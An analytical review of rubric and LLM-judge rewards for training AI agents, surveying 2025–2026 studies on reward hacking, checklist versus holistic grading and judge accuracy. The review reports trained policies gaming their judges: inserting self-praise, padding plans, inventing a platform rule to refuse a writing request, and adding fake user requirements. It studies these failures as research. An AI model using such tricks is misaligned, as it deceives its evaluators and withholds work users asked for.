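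### What developers saw in 2025

Several teams that trained models on rubrics in 2025 ran into reward hacking and described what they changed. The three reports below concern written answers, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow requests with many separate instructions. The model received a reward of 1 if the judge found that its answer met every rubric item and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, it started adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave it unearned credit. The model had learned to cause judge errors rather than satisfy the rubric literally, since praising an answer doesn't meet any of the items.

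He and colleagues trained the judge on item-by-item decisions by human experts, which raised its agreement with experts from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the F1 score). They also added two requirements to every rubric, that the response be clean and free of "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation" and that its last sentence be complete.

A request for number jokes for a kindergarten class shows the effect of the new rubric items. The policy trained without them added a note after each joke listing the requirements it met, then revised the set and presented "final" versions until the text broke off. The policy trained with them wrote five jokes and stopped.

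The example for the improved judge is less reassuring. A user asks for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the original judge wrote draft after draft while commenting on its exclamation marks. Training with the improved judge got rid of the commentary and produced a single tidy invitation, but it used ten exclamation marks.

The training still raised the share of *AdvancedIF* requests on which the model met every item from 51.4% to 58.1%, with a different model, o3-mini, as the judge. He and colleagues write that the added items fully solved the hacking problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples and don't report how often hacking occurred with and without the items.

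Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with an emphasis on creative and emotionally sensitive writing. The model quickly learned to exploit particular rubric items, and this hacking was worst in the early stages, which covered only a few abilities. The researchers collected the answers with suspiciously high scores, sorted the tricks into types and wrote a separate rubric to catch them. If an answer opens with praise of the user's question or includes praise of the answer itself, its reward is zero, however good the rest is.

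This defence reduced the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, so Huang and colleagues could train for longer. The trained model gained 5.2 points on average across seven benchmarks, but that figure reflects their whole method, and they don't report how much the defence contributed by itself.

A model can also satisfy their defence to the letter. The detection prompt defines opening praise as praise in the first sentence, so an answer that begins "Sure. What a great question!" would pass. The researchers don't report that the model found this loophole, but models tend to find loopholes like this in training.

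In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) went further by having stronger judges and human experts check the results. They trained a Qwen model, also with 30 billion parameters, to write research plans. A frozen copy of the model from before training judged each plan against a ten-item rubric for its research goal, drawn from a published paper that had tackled the problem. An item counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines on matters such as cost, justification and overlooked flaws.

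In early experiments, the plans became much longer. Goel and colleagues point out that a longer plan is more likely to touch on any given rubric item and that language-model judges tend to favour long outputs. They did not limit the length of the policy's reasoning but penalized any final plan of more than 750 words. They also told the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it, because its grades had been too lenient.

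The training judge's scores rose throughout training. Scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, also rose until about step 120, when the two diverged. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker judge's scores. On cost and effort, the training judge's scores rose while Claude's fell. Goel and colleagues used this comparison to choose the model from step 100 for their main results.

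Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared the trained model's plans with the original model's on 100 research goals. Three experts assessed each goal, and the work took 225 hours in total.

| Question for the experts | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Sounder investigation | 72.5% |
| Better predicted outcomes | 73.4% |
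| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The result closely resembles the effort-allocation example, with large gains on the stated requirements and a loss of simplicity. But the cause here was the judge, which assessed cost and effort poorly even though the guidelines told it to consider them.

The table is also good evidence that rubric training can be worthwhile despite its side effects, since the experts clearly preferred the trained model overall. But they only saw plans from step 100, before the judges' scores diverged, so the table doesn't show how much worse the later plans were.

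### Every reward is a proxy

Defenders of rubrics can accept most of this evidence and still recommend rubrics, because the alternatives, such as a reward model trained on human preferences or a plain 1–10 score from a judge, are also proxies. Skalse and colleagues warned that learned rewards in general are "almost certainly hackable", but they also observed that developers had usually avoided hacking in practice. The useful comparison is how soon policies hack each kind of reward and how much they improve before that happens.

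One can reasonably argue that agents take longer to hack a rubric than a single overall score. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that hacking often arises because a reward squeezes too much into a single number, and that spelling out the criteria leaves a policy fewer loopholes. The slower decline that Zhang and colleagues saw with carefully revised rubrics partly fits this view, but it also means that a hastily written rubric may offer little protection.

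Rubric training doesn't always produce longer answers either. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small experiment that trained Qwen3-4B on *AdvancedIF* requests with expert-written rubric items. On 81 validation requests, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while the answers became a third shorter. Requests in this set often limit length or format, so padding may have lowered the score. The researchers used the same 81 requests to choose the best version of the model, and the reported gains are in the rubric score, so the experiment can't rule out other kinds of hacking.

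Defenders can also point out that some of the repairs took little work. He et al. added two sentences to each rubric, and Huang et al. wrote one extra rubric. Sceptics would answer that self-praise is unusually easy to spot. If an agent stops checking whether its fix broke other invoices, nothing in the trajectory looks strange, and people can only write a rubric item against a fault they know about.

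Theory can't settle which of these positions is right. Skalse and colleagues prove that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will produce it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies to optimization that never stops, whereas developers can stop early, as Goel and colleagues did. How much the unlisted work suffers depends on how strongly it competes with the listed work, which varies by task. None of the three reports from 2025 includes a comparison with the same policy trained on a rubric-free score. A fair test would include that comparison and have a reference panel grade both policies at regular intervals without seeing the rubric.

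## The case for judging the whole

Supporters and critics of rubrics mostly agree that a perfect rubric would list everything that matters, with the right weights. A third view is that no list would be enough, because the quality of work depends on how its parts fit together. On this view, a capable judge should weigh everything at once. It can read a rubric first as a reminder of what to look for, but nobody should add up its marks on separate items.

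Teachers were arguing about whether to mark essays point by point or as a whole long before language models existed, and much of what they worked out also applies to judges of AI agents.

### What a list of criteria leaves out

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) questions point-by-point marking of university work that has no single correct answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. In what Sadler calls analytic grading, the teacher judges the work on each preset criterion and usually combines the judgments with a formula, often a weighted sum. In holistic grading, the teacher grades the work from an impression of the whole, then explains the grade.

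Experienced markers often find that scoring a paper by criteria gives a different result from judging it as a whole. They may consider a paper brilliant even though it doesn't excel on every criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them. Sometimes they can name the quality that made the difference, but it isn't among the criteria they promised students they would use. Markers commonly respond by adjusting the marks on the criteria until the total matches the grade they already think is right.

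Sadler traces the disagreement partly to sampling. Published marking schemes for written work usually contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 from such schemes and could have found more. Any list short enough to use therefore leaves out most of what might matter. Some qualities can't go on a list because markers recognise them from experience but can't put them into words.

Criteria also interact. In the billing example, a hypothesis and a relevant command are worth much more together if the command tests the hypothesis. That rubric has an item for this combination, but six criteria allow 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations. The rubric's writer would have to know in advance which of them matter. A marker who looks at the whole work can notice an important combination when it occurs.

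A set of criteria passes Sadler's demanding test if nobody can find or create an outstanding work that falls short on some criterion, or a poor work that is strong on all of them. Training a policy on a rubric is rather like trying many thousands of times to produce a poor work that is strong on every criterion.

His evidence comes from conversations with academics and earlier research on judgment, and he did not measure how often the two methods disagree. He also excludes tasks whose criteria fully define quality, such as devising a solution method judged only on whether it works, how efficient it is and how it handles hard cases. Some agent tasks are close to this, so his argument applies better to an agent that writes a research report than to one that must make a program run faster without changing its output.

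### Why overall grades are hard to trust

The usual reply is that anything can influence an overall judgment, including things that should not count. Sadler accepts much of this. Studies since the 1920s have found that an average paper gets a lower grade when it follows a run of excellent ones, that teachers' opinions of a student affect the marks, and that standards drift over a long session. He doubts that judging each criterion separately avoids all these problems, but he concedes that the flaws of preset criteria do not by themselves prove the case for holistic grading. He mainly argues that even if markers made no mistakes, the two methods would give many works different grades, and the overall grade would be closer to the truth.

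One documented mistake of human raters is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this effect, and related ones in language models, as the reason for having a judge rule on one item at a time.

Overall scores also make a judge's weaknesses harder to find. *Autorubric* reports one test of written responses in which a judge recognised 70% of those that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. An overall score would hide this gap, and a developer would not know to expect a policy trained with that judge to write too much.

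*Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, avoids overall scores partly because they require a strong judge. That objection should weaken as judges improve.

For agents, judging the whole can mean giving one verdict on a step without splitting the standard into items, or giving one verdict on an entire trajectory. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents. Every judge model tested detected errors more accurately when it examined single steps or parts of a report than when it examined the whole trajectory or report, both with and without rubrics. This is probably because local errors are harder to notice in a long record.

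Scoring each dimension of a rubric separately had less consistent results in the same tests. It helped strong judges most, and the extra structure could add noise for judges that handled long texts poorly. This evidence favours judging short pieces of work over long ones, but it doesn't show that a judge should always score items separately. It also complicates the claim that rubrics help weak judges most.

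### Checklists against overall verdicts in training

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods as training rewards for written answers. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, on about 56,000 requests with explicit constraints, such as a length limit or a word to avoid. For the checklist reward, another model first turned each request into yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. The judge answered each question separately, and the reward was the share of items it marked as met. For the overall reward, the judge gave a single yes or no on whether the answer satisfied the whole request.

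Two rates describe how a judge errs. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Let p and q be the sensitivity and specificity of the overall verdict, and p′ and q′ the same rates for a single item. The ideal reward is 1 if an answer meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. On a correct answer, the average squared distance between the actual and the ideal reward is

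overall verdict: 1 − p

checklist: (1 − p′)² + p′(1 − p′) / k

where k is the number of items and the judge's errors on them are independent. The checklist comes closer to the ideal whenever p′ is at least as high as p. More items reduce the second term, which is random noise, but not the first.

On an incorrect answer, the corresponding distances are

overall verdict: 1 − q

checklist: at most (1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1)m)² + 1 / (4k)

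where m is the share of items that the answer really meets. The term with m is the cost of partial credit. An answer that should have three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel" earns 2/3 if it fails only on the last requirement, although the ideal reward is 0. A longer checklist can't remove this cost, and a judge with low specificity adds to it by approving items that the answer failed.

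Dash and colleagues measured these rates on answers from the untrained policy, using programs that check the constraints exactly. The judges were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, open models from OpenAI with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

| Judge | Sensitivity, overall | Sensitivity, per item | Specificity, overall | Specificity, per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B | 0.477 | 0.873 | 0.662 | 0.717 |
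| 120B | 0.552 | 0.860 | 0.709 | 0.712 |

The smaller judge rejected more than half of the correct answers when it had to give an overall verdict. With six items, its average squared error on a correct answer was 0.52 for the overall verdict and 0.03 for the checklist. On an answer that missed one of the six items, the checklist did worse, with an error of about 0.6 compared with 0.34 for the overall verdict, because it gave so much partial credit.

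These distances don't map directly onto GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward, so a score that is equally too high for every answer does no harm. The ranking of answers matters more. Suppose the judge scores one answer that meets all six requirements and one that misses a single requirement. If its errors are independent, the measured rates imply the following:

| Judge and method | Ranks the better answer higher | Tie | Ranks it lower |
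|---|---|---|---|
| 20B, overall verdict | 32% | 51% | 18% |
| 20B, checklist | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| 120B, overall verdict | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| 120B, checklist | 53% | 28% | 18% |

With the smaller judge, the checklist gets many more pairs right than the overall verdict does, without getting more wrong. With the larger judge, the checklist separates more pairs, but both methods are right about three times as often as they are wrong. The calculation probably makes the overall verdict look better than it is, because a near miss is harder to reject than the average incorrect answer.

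The training results follow a similar pattern. With the 20B judge, the checklist brought the policy to 84.20% on IFEval, the test of explicit instructions that programs can check, while the overall verdict brought it to 80.80%. With the 120B judge, the overall verdict came out slightly ahead:

| Reward, with the 120B judge | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.89% | 87.60% | 35.67% |
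| Checklist | 85.00% | 90.20% | 40.00% |
| Overall verdict | 85.58% | 88.00% | 39.17% |

The reversal on IFEval is only 0.58 points, or about three of the test's 541 prompts, and the researchers reported the best run from several learning rates, so the result is better described as a tie. The 3.4-point lead with the smaller judge, or about 18 prompts, is more convincing.

A tie is still a good result for overall judging, because IFEval should suit checklists particularly well. Its requirements are separate and explicit, and nothing else counts towards the score, so it resembles the tasks that Sadler excluded from his argument. If a strong judge needs no checklist on IFEval, the advantage of checklists on other tasks may well shrink as judges improve.

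Part of the problem may have been the checklists. When Dash and colleagues used the true constraints as the items, the policy trained with the 120B judge reached 86.58% after 200 steps, compared with 84.00% for the generated checklists at that point. That is also higher than the final score with the overall verdict. The per-item rates in the first table also come from the true constraints, so they are probably better than the judge's rates on generated items.

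The larger judge's overall verdicts also seem to have been more useful than their measured sensitivity suggests. Dash and colleagues give the example of a request for two science fiction books, followed by a set closing phrase. An answer that names *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the programs, but a judge may reject it because many people class these books as political fiction. IFEval counts this rejection as a mistake, although the judge may have caught a problem that matters to the user, which is what overall judging is supposed to do.

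MATH500 and AIME are sets of mathematics problems. The training data contained no mathematics, and the researchers included these tests mainly to check that the policy hadn't lost other abilities. Checklists scored higher on both tests with either judge. With the 120B judge, the lead was 2.2 points on MATH500, or about 11 problems, and 0.83 points on AIME 2024, or a quarter of one problem.

Dash and colleagues suggest that partial credit may give the policy more information than a yes or no. If so, an overall score from 1 to 10 might also have helped, but they did not test one. Oddly, training with the exact programs produced the best IFEval score (88.92%) but almost no gain on MATH500 (87.80%), so the mathematics results are hard to interpret as evidence about the quality of a reward.

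Checklists can't make up for a judge that is too weak. When the untrained policy served as a fixed judge, with checklists from a much stronger model, training left the IFEval score unchanged at 73.83%. When the policy judged itself as it trained, it became more lenient towards its own answers until it approved nearly every item, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1% by step 400. Dash and colleagues prevented this collapse, partly by also training the model on correctly labelled judgments, but the gain was then only about three points. All these experiments used one starting model and one kind of task.

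### Overall scores under longer training

A strong judge's overall verdict can work well as a reward at first but fail once a policy has trained on it for long enough. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a judge that gave each written answer an overall score from 0 to 9. The judge's instructions included general rules, such as prioritizing precise instruction-following, but no checklist for each request.

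The researchers chose GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores as correct. It scored a large set of answers, and they trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others, the reasoning judges, were also trained on the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies during training, but its scores were not used directly to train them.

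Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking its reward. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while the gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but none prevented it. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't help.

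Reasoning judges appeared to solve the problem. The gold judge's scores for policies trained with them rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. The judges' accuracy before training would not have predicted this. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9, but only the non-reasoning judge led to ordinary reward hacking.

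The researchers read the answers and found that the best-scoring policy had stopped doing what users asked. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed. The policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule against essays of that length. The gold judge treated the rule as real and gave the answer 9 out of 9. The researchers inspected 100 of the policy's answers, and all of them used this strategy.

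The gold judge already had instructions to give very low marks to answers designed to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but the judge still missed it.

The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from another model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, although it was trained from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. On harder practical questions it scored only 39.1%. A second policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions, about level with OpenAI's o3. This policy had learned to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own.

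The high scores therefore reflected outputs that fool judges, including one that had no part in the training. It is less certain that these outputs would fool judges in general, because GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, and the researchers did not repeat the Arena-Hard comparison with another company's judge. Training against reasoning judges that had not learned from the gold judge's reasoning led to the usual hacking, in which only the training judge gave high scores. One explanation is that a close copy of the gold judge has the same weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the copy also fools the original. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a reference panel to detect hacking, because the scores from a panel with the same weaknesses as the training judge would rise steadily.

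Giving the judge a rubric didn't prevent hacking either. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge write a rubric for each request and showed it to the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, which still gave one overall score, the kind that did best in the medical experiments of *Rubrics as Rewards*. The rubric raised the judge's agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9 before any special training and from 87.8 to 89.7 afterwards, but policies trained with the rubric-guided judge hacked the reward much as before. The study didn't test a weighted sum of separate verdicts on each item, so it can't show whether that would have resisted hacking for longer.

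GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that accepted the invented rules, also gave the overall verdicts that matched checklists in Dash and colleagues' experiments. Their policy trained for 500 steps, and programs confirmed that it had improved. Liu and colleagues' policies trained for longer, with larger batches, before they learned the refusal trick. A policy trained for long enough on either GPT-OSS-120B's overall verdicts or its checklist scores might learn a similar trick.

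## Do rubrics make judges more accurate before any training?

Reward hacking exploits mistakes that a judge already makes, so it matters how accurate the judge is before any agent is trained against it. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made judges of every size clearly more accurate when rating good medical answers and deliberately worsened copies of them. Results are more mixed when judges rate agents' actions, mainly because so much depends on who writes the rubric.

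### Picking the expert's next click

The most detailed test on agent steps uses web browsing. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) collected 776 decision points from 220 browsing tasks in *WEB-SHEPHERD*. Each has five possible next actions, such as clicking a link or filling in a search box. A human expert took one, and language models proposed the other four. Because several next steps are often sensible, the researchers removed proposals that would have worked as well as the expert's action.

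The judge reads the user's request, the agent's history, a text version of the page and one proposed action with the reasoning behind it. Without a checklist, it rates the action's helpfulness from 1 to 5. With a checklist, it marks each item "yes", "in progress" or "no". The items are usually two to five fairly broad subgoals of the task. For example, setting two filters on a shop's search page counts as one subgoal.

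The benchmark ranks the five actions by score and reports three measures. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of

1 / (rank of the expert's action)

over all decision points, given here as a percentage. The expert's action earns 100 in first place, 50 in second and 20 in last. A random ranking would average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5, or 45.7. Step accuracy is the share of decision points at which the expert's action comes first, which would be 20% by chance. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which it comes first at every step.

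The following results are for WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and similar sites. The reference checklists came with the benchmark. In the "own" rows, each judge wrote its own checklist from the request.

| Judge | Checklist | Mean reciprocal rank | Step accuracy | Trajectory accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 34.4 | 5.8% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reference | 60.0 | 39.1% | 15% |
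| GPT-4o-mini | Own | 51.3 | 30.4% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | None | 59.2 | 37.7% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | Reference | 69.7 | 53.6% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | Own | 55.4 | 34.8% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 54.6 | 31.9% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Reference | 52.3 | 30.4% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Own | 52.4 | 31.9% | 0% |

Reference checklists clearly helped the two GPT models choose single steps. Qwen did worse with them by only one decision point out of 69, and it gained 4 to 11 points of mean reciprocal rank on the other part of the benchmark, which uses recorded tasks from real websites.

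Trajectory accuracy hardly changed for GPT-4o or Qwen, but this part of the benchmark is too small to support much of a conclusion. The figures are all multiples of 5%, which implies only 20 tasks, so GPT-4o got three tasks fully right with or without the checklist. The measure is also very strict, since a judge that is right at 53.6% of steps would get all of a four-step task right only about 8% of the time if its errors were independent. On the largest group of 121 recorded tasks, the reference checklist raised trajectory accuracy from 3.3% to 11.6% for GPT-4o and from 0.8% to 12.4% for GPT-4o-mini, while Qwen stayed at 1.7%. Checklists can therefore help over a whole task, but even with one, the two GPT models made at least one mistake in nearly nine tasks out of ten.

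### Two reasons to discount the gain

Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini did worse than a random ranking. It may have given several actions the same rating, and the benchmark may count ties against the expert. If so, part of the checklist's benefit comes simply from producing finer scores.

Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the 1–5 rating with three labels (helpful, neutral and not helpful), and GPT-4o's mean reciprocal rank on WebArena fell from 59.2 to 44.9. Adding the "in progress" label to the checklists raised GPT-4o-mini's average across the whole benchmark from 59.3 to 63.3. It makes sense that this label helps, because a subgoal usually takes several actions. If the judge could only answer yes or no, typing the right words into a search box would score the same as clicking on an advertisement, since neither completes a subgoal.

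The other reason is that the reference checklists may contain knowledge that the judges lack. In the training data that Kim and colleagues built alongside the benchmark, GPT-4o wrote the checklists after seeing an expert's route through the site. A model that sees only the user's request has to guess how the site works. Kim and colleagues found checklists that assumed a site could filter its results when it couldn't, and one that included a visit to a customer reviews section that didn't exist. A judge that follows such a checklist will mark down an agent for doing the right thing.

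In the "own" rows of the table, GPT-4o did slightly worse with its own checklist than with none, though on the recorded tasks its own checklists made little difference. GPT-4o-mini kept most of its gain on WebArena and improved by 8 to 11 points on the recorded tasks. So the weaker judge benefited from writing down the subgoals first, while the stronger one seems to have needed information it didn't have. The medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues raised the same problem, but those rubrics helped even when their writer had no reference answer.

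When Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare generated checklists with the reference ones, it rated its own 4.16 out of 5. A checklist can evidently look complete and sensible to a language model without improving the judge's performance.

### What a trained judge adds

Kim and colleagues also trained judges, called Web-Shepherd, from small Qwen models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Annotators carried out 851 tasks on 50 websites, producing 9,473 expert actions, and language models generated 30,960 worse alternatives. The paper reports 40,000 step-level preference pairs, a figure that seems to count both the expert actions and the alternatives. The judges learn to write a short assessment of each step and then mark each checklist item.

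With reference checklists, the 8-billion-parameter version reached a mean reciprocal rank of 97.8 on WebArena and got 17 of the 20 tasks completely right. With its own checklists, it reached 96.5 and got 16 tasks completely right. Training on examples of good and bad steps therefore helped far more than giving an untrained judge a checklist. But the checklist still helped, because a 3-billion-parameter version trained without one did substantially worse.

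Fine scores matter for Web-Shepherd too. Instead of taking its written "yes" or "no" at face value, the system uses the probability that the model assigns to each label. An item's score is

P(yes) + 0.5 × P(in progress)

averaged over five samples, and the score for the step is the average over the items. Across the whole benchmark, this gave the 8-billion-parameter judge a trajectory accuracy of 63.7%. Reading the labels from a single response gave 14.8%, with the same model and the same checklists.

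A more practical test is whether the judge helps an agent finish its task. The researchers used best-of-n selection at each step, with five candidate actions. The table shows the share of 165 WebArena tasks that the agent completed:

| Judge | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini without a checklist | 15.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
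| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.5% | 39.4% |

When the untrained judge guided the agent without a checklist, the agent finished 13 fewer tasks than it did alone. With a checklist, it finished one more than it did alone. When the same judge with a checklist guided the stronger GPT-4o agent, that agent finished eight fewer tasks than it did alone. A checklist can therefore raise a judge's mean reciprocal rank by more than 25 points and still leave the judge no better than having none.

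Web-Shepherd remained reliable under this mild optimization pressure, and it tended to give the last step of an attempt a higher score when the attempt had succeeded. GPT-4o-mini's scores had no clear relation to success. One of Web-Shepherd's most common mistakes was giving scrolling a low score when the next part of the page held what the agent needed.

### Agreement with people about whole trajectories

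*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) tested judges on complete attempts, or trajectories, which takes a broader skill than picking the best click. GPT-4o wrote a separate rubric for each type of task. For an agent that chains calls to online services, for instance, the rubric covers whether the agent chose the right service, filled in the parameters correctly and recovered from errors. The judge scores every step from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions and estimates how relevant the step is to that dimension. The trajectory's score is a weighted average that counts later steps more heavily.

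Three annotators rated agent trajectories on WebArena and two other benchmarks. On WebArena, the correlations between the judges' scores and the human ratings were as follows, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fixed generic rubric | 0.51 |
| No rubric | 0.64 |
| Fixed rubric for the domain | 0.65 |
| Generic rubric with step-by-step reasoning and as many judge calls as AdaRubric | 0.68 |
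| AdaRubric without its filter | 0.71–0.75 |
| AdaRubric with its filter | 0.79 |

The paper's headline comparison, 0.79 against 0.64, probably overstates the rubric's advantage. The filter rejects any trajectory that scores too low on even one dimension and keeps only 61.5% of the pairs, so a judge may look more accurate simply because the filter removed cases it would have got wrong. Without the filter, the lead is 0.07 to 0.11 over judging with no rubric and 0.03 to 0.07 over the generic rubric with the same number of judge calls. Small differences in this table also deserve some caution, because one generic rubric reaches 0.68 and another only 0.51 for no clear reason.

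Software repair offers a cleaner test because a program can check whether the agent's patch works. On 300 trajectories from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, scores from task-specific rubrics correlated at 0.72 with passing the tests, even without the filter, compared with 0.59 for scores from a judge with no rubric. Together with the human ratings, this is decent evidence that a task-specific rubric helps a judge assess an agent's work.

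The fixed generic rubric, which did poorly, covered helpfulness, fluency and safety. These dimensions suit a chat assistant better than an agent. An agent that calls the right service and returns a compact block of data has done its job but isn't fluent, and this rubric makes the judge score fluency when it could otherwise ignore it. Gunjal and colleagues also found a generic rubric useless as a training reward for medical answers. Here, the generic rubric appears to have made the judge less accurate than it was with no rubric.

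Five experts rated how completely each kind of rubric covered what mattered in a task. Generic rubrics scored 1.6 out of 5, GPT-4o's task-specific rubrics 4.1, and expert-written rubrics 4.5. The expert-written rubrics covered situations that GPT-4o's sometimes missed, such as what an agent should do when a site asks it to prove it is human or limits how many requests it can send.

### When checklists fail to help

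The results for written answers are weaker. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judges, from models with 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways, for example by making them longer or shorter, making the items more specific or revising its first draft. In this form of rubric-guided overall judgment, the judge answered each item with yes, no or not applicable, and then gave an overall verdict.

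In one task, judges picked the better answer in each of 885 pairs. Other researchers had designed many of these pairs to mislead judges, for instance by making the worse answer look more polished. Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, but GPT-4o did worst with a checklist it had revised itself.

Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using checklists only when the judge's verdicts were inconsistent. The judge first compared each pair ten times without a checklist. If its votes were split by more than a set amount, it compared the pair again with a checklist. This selective approach made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, and for several judges it beat both using checklists for every pair and never using them. When the judge already gives the same verdict all ten times, a checklist may do little except introduce new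 errors.

In the other task, judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, aiming to match the average human rating. Here selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. For all eight judges, using no checklist ranked between the best and worst options, and no type of checklist was reliably better than the others. Small judges didn't gain much from checklists on either task, which is some evidence against the idea that checklists help weak judges most.

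These human ratings are a weak standard, though. They cover only 250 answers, and the correlation between the experts' ratings was just 0.353 on the easier requests and 0.519 on the harder ones. This disagreement limits how closely any judge can match the experts. Most of the requests were also open-ended, so two experts could reasonably want different things from an answer.

### Which items match human ratings

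Furuhashi and colleagues first sorted checklists by whether they had brought a 7-billion-parameter judge's scores closer to human ratings. They then removed items one at a time to see whether each had helped or hurt that agreement. In the checklists that had made agreement worse, about 40% of the items were individually harmful, though the effect of any one item was usually small.

The researchers then read 293 items. Of those that improved agreement, 60% restated an explicit requirement in the request, and about 30% covered something important that the request didn't state. Surprisingly, more than 85% of the items that reduced agreement looked usable, and 77% of those usable items matched criteria that people had written for the same requests. Only about 10% of the items that reduced agreement failed to address the content of the answer properly.

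When a sensible checklist item makes a judge less accurate, Furuhashi and colleagues mostly blame the human ratings, which may rest on vague or shifting standards. A small judge may also answer a good checklist question wrongly, or give a minor item too much weight in its overall verdict. Or the raters may have judged each answer as a whole, as Sadler describes, and given low marks to some answers that met every listed requirement. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but they call for different remedies. Developers should trust the checklist more than the ratings if the raters are at fault, but trust the ratings more if Sadler is right.

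Some items give the judge the answer. For a request to differentiate 2x² + 5x, one method produced an item that checks whether the response reaches 4x + 5, so a judge that can't do the calculation can still grade the response correctly.

### Judges that favour their own work

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that judges favour their own outputs even when a rubric asks narrow questions. A question such as whether an essay contains a comma should leave less room for favouritism than a request for a score out of 10.

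They used written answers and code for which a program can check every item exactly. They looked only at items that an output had failed, and measured how often a judge wrongly marked them as met:

self-preference ratio = (error rate on the judge's own failed items) / (average error rate on unrelated models' failed items)

A lenient judge has a ratio of 1 if it passes everyone's failures equally often. A ratio of 1.5 means the judge is 50% more likely to pass its own failures than those of others.

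On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The effect was much larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where each item is a unit test and the judge must work out whether the code passes. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5. But four of the 12 judges showed no significant preference for their own code.

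GPT-5's ratio is large partly because the error rate in its denominator is very small. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its decisions correct, so it rarely passed other models' failures. Strong models also fail mainly on hard problems, where any judge makes more mistakes. Pombal and colleagues checked the effect of difficulty by comparing outputs within groups that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in most groups, but GPT-OSS-120B's dropped to about 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain a good part of that model's apparent bias.

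Self-preference probably comes from repeated mistakes rather than favoritism. A model that misreads a problem when writing code is likely to misread it the same way when checking the code, and so conclude that the test passes. This matters for training agents because developers often use a judge from the same family as the policy, as Goel and colleagues did. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make reward hacking start sooner, but they did not test this.

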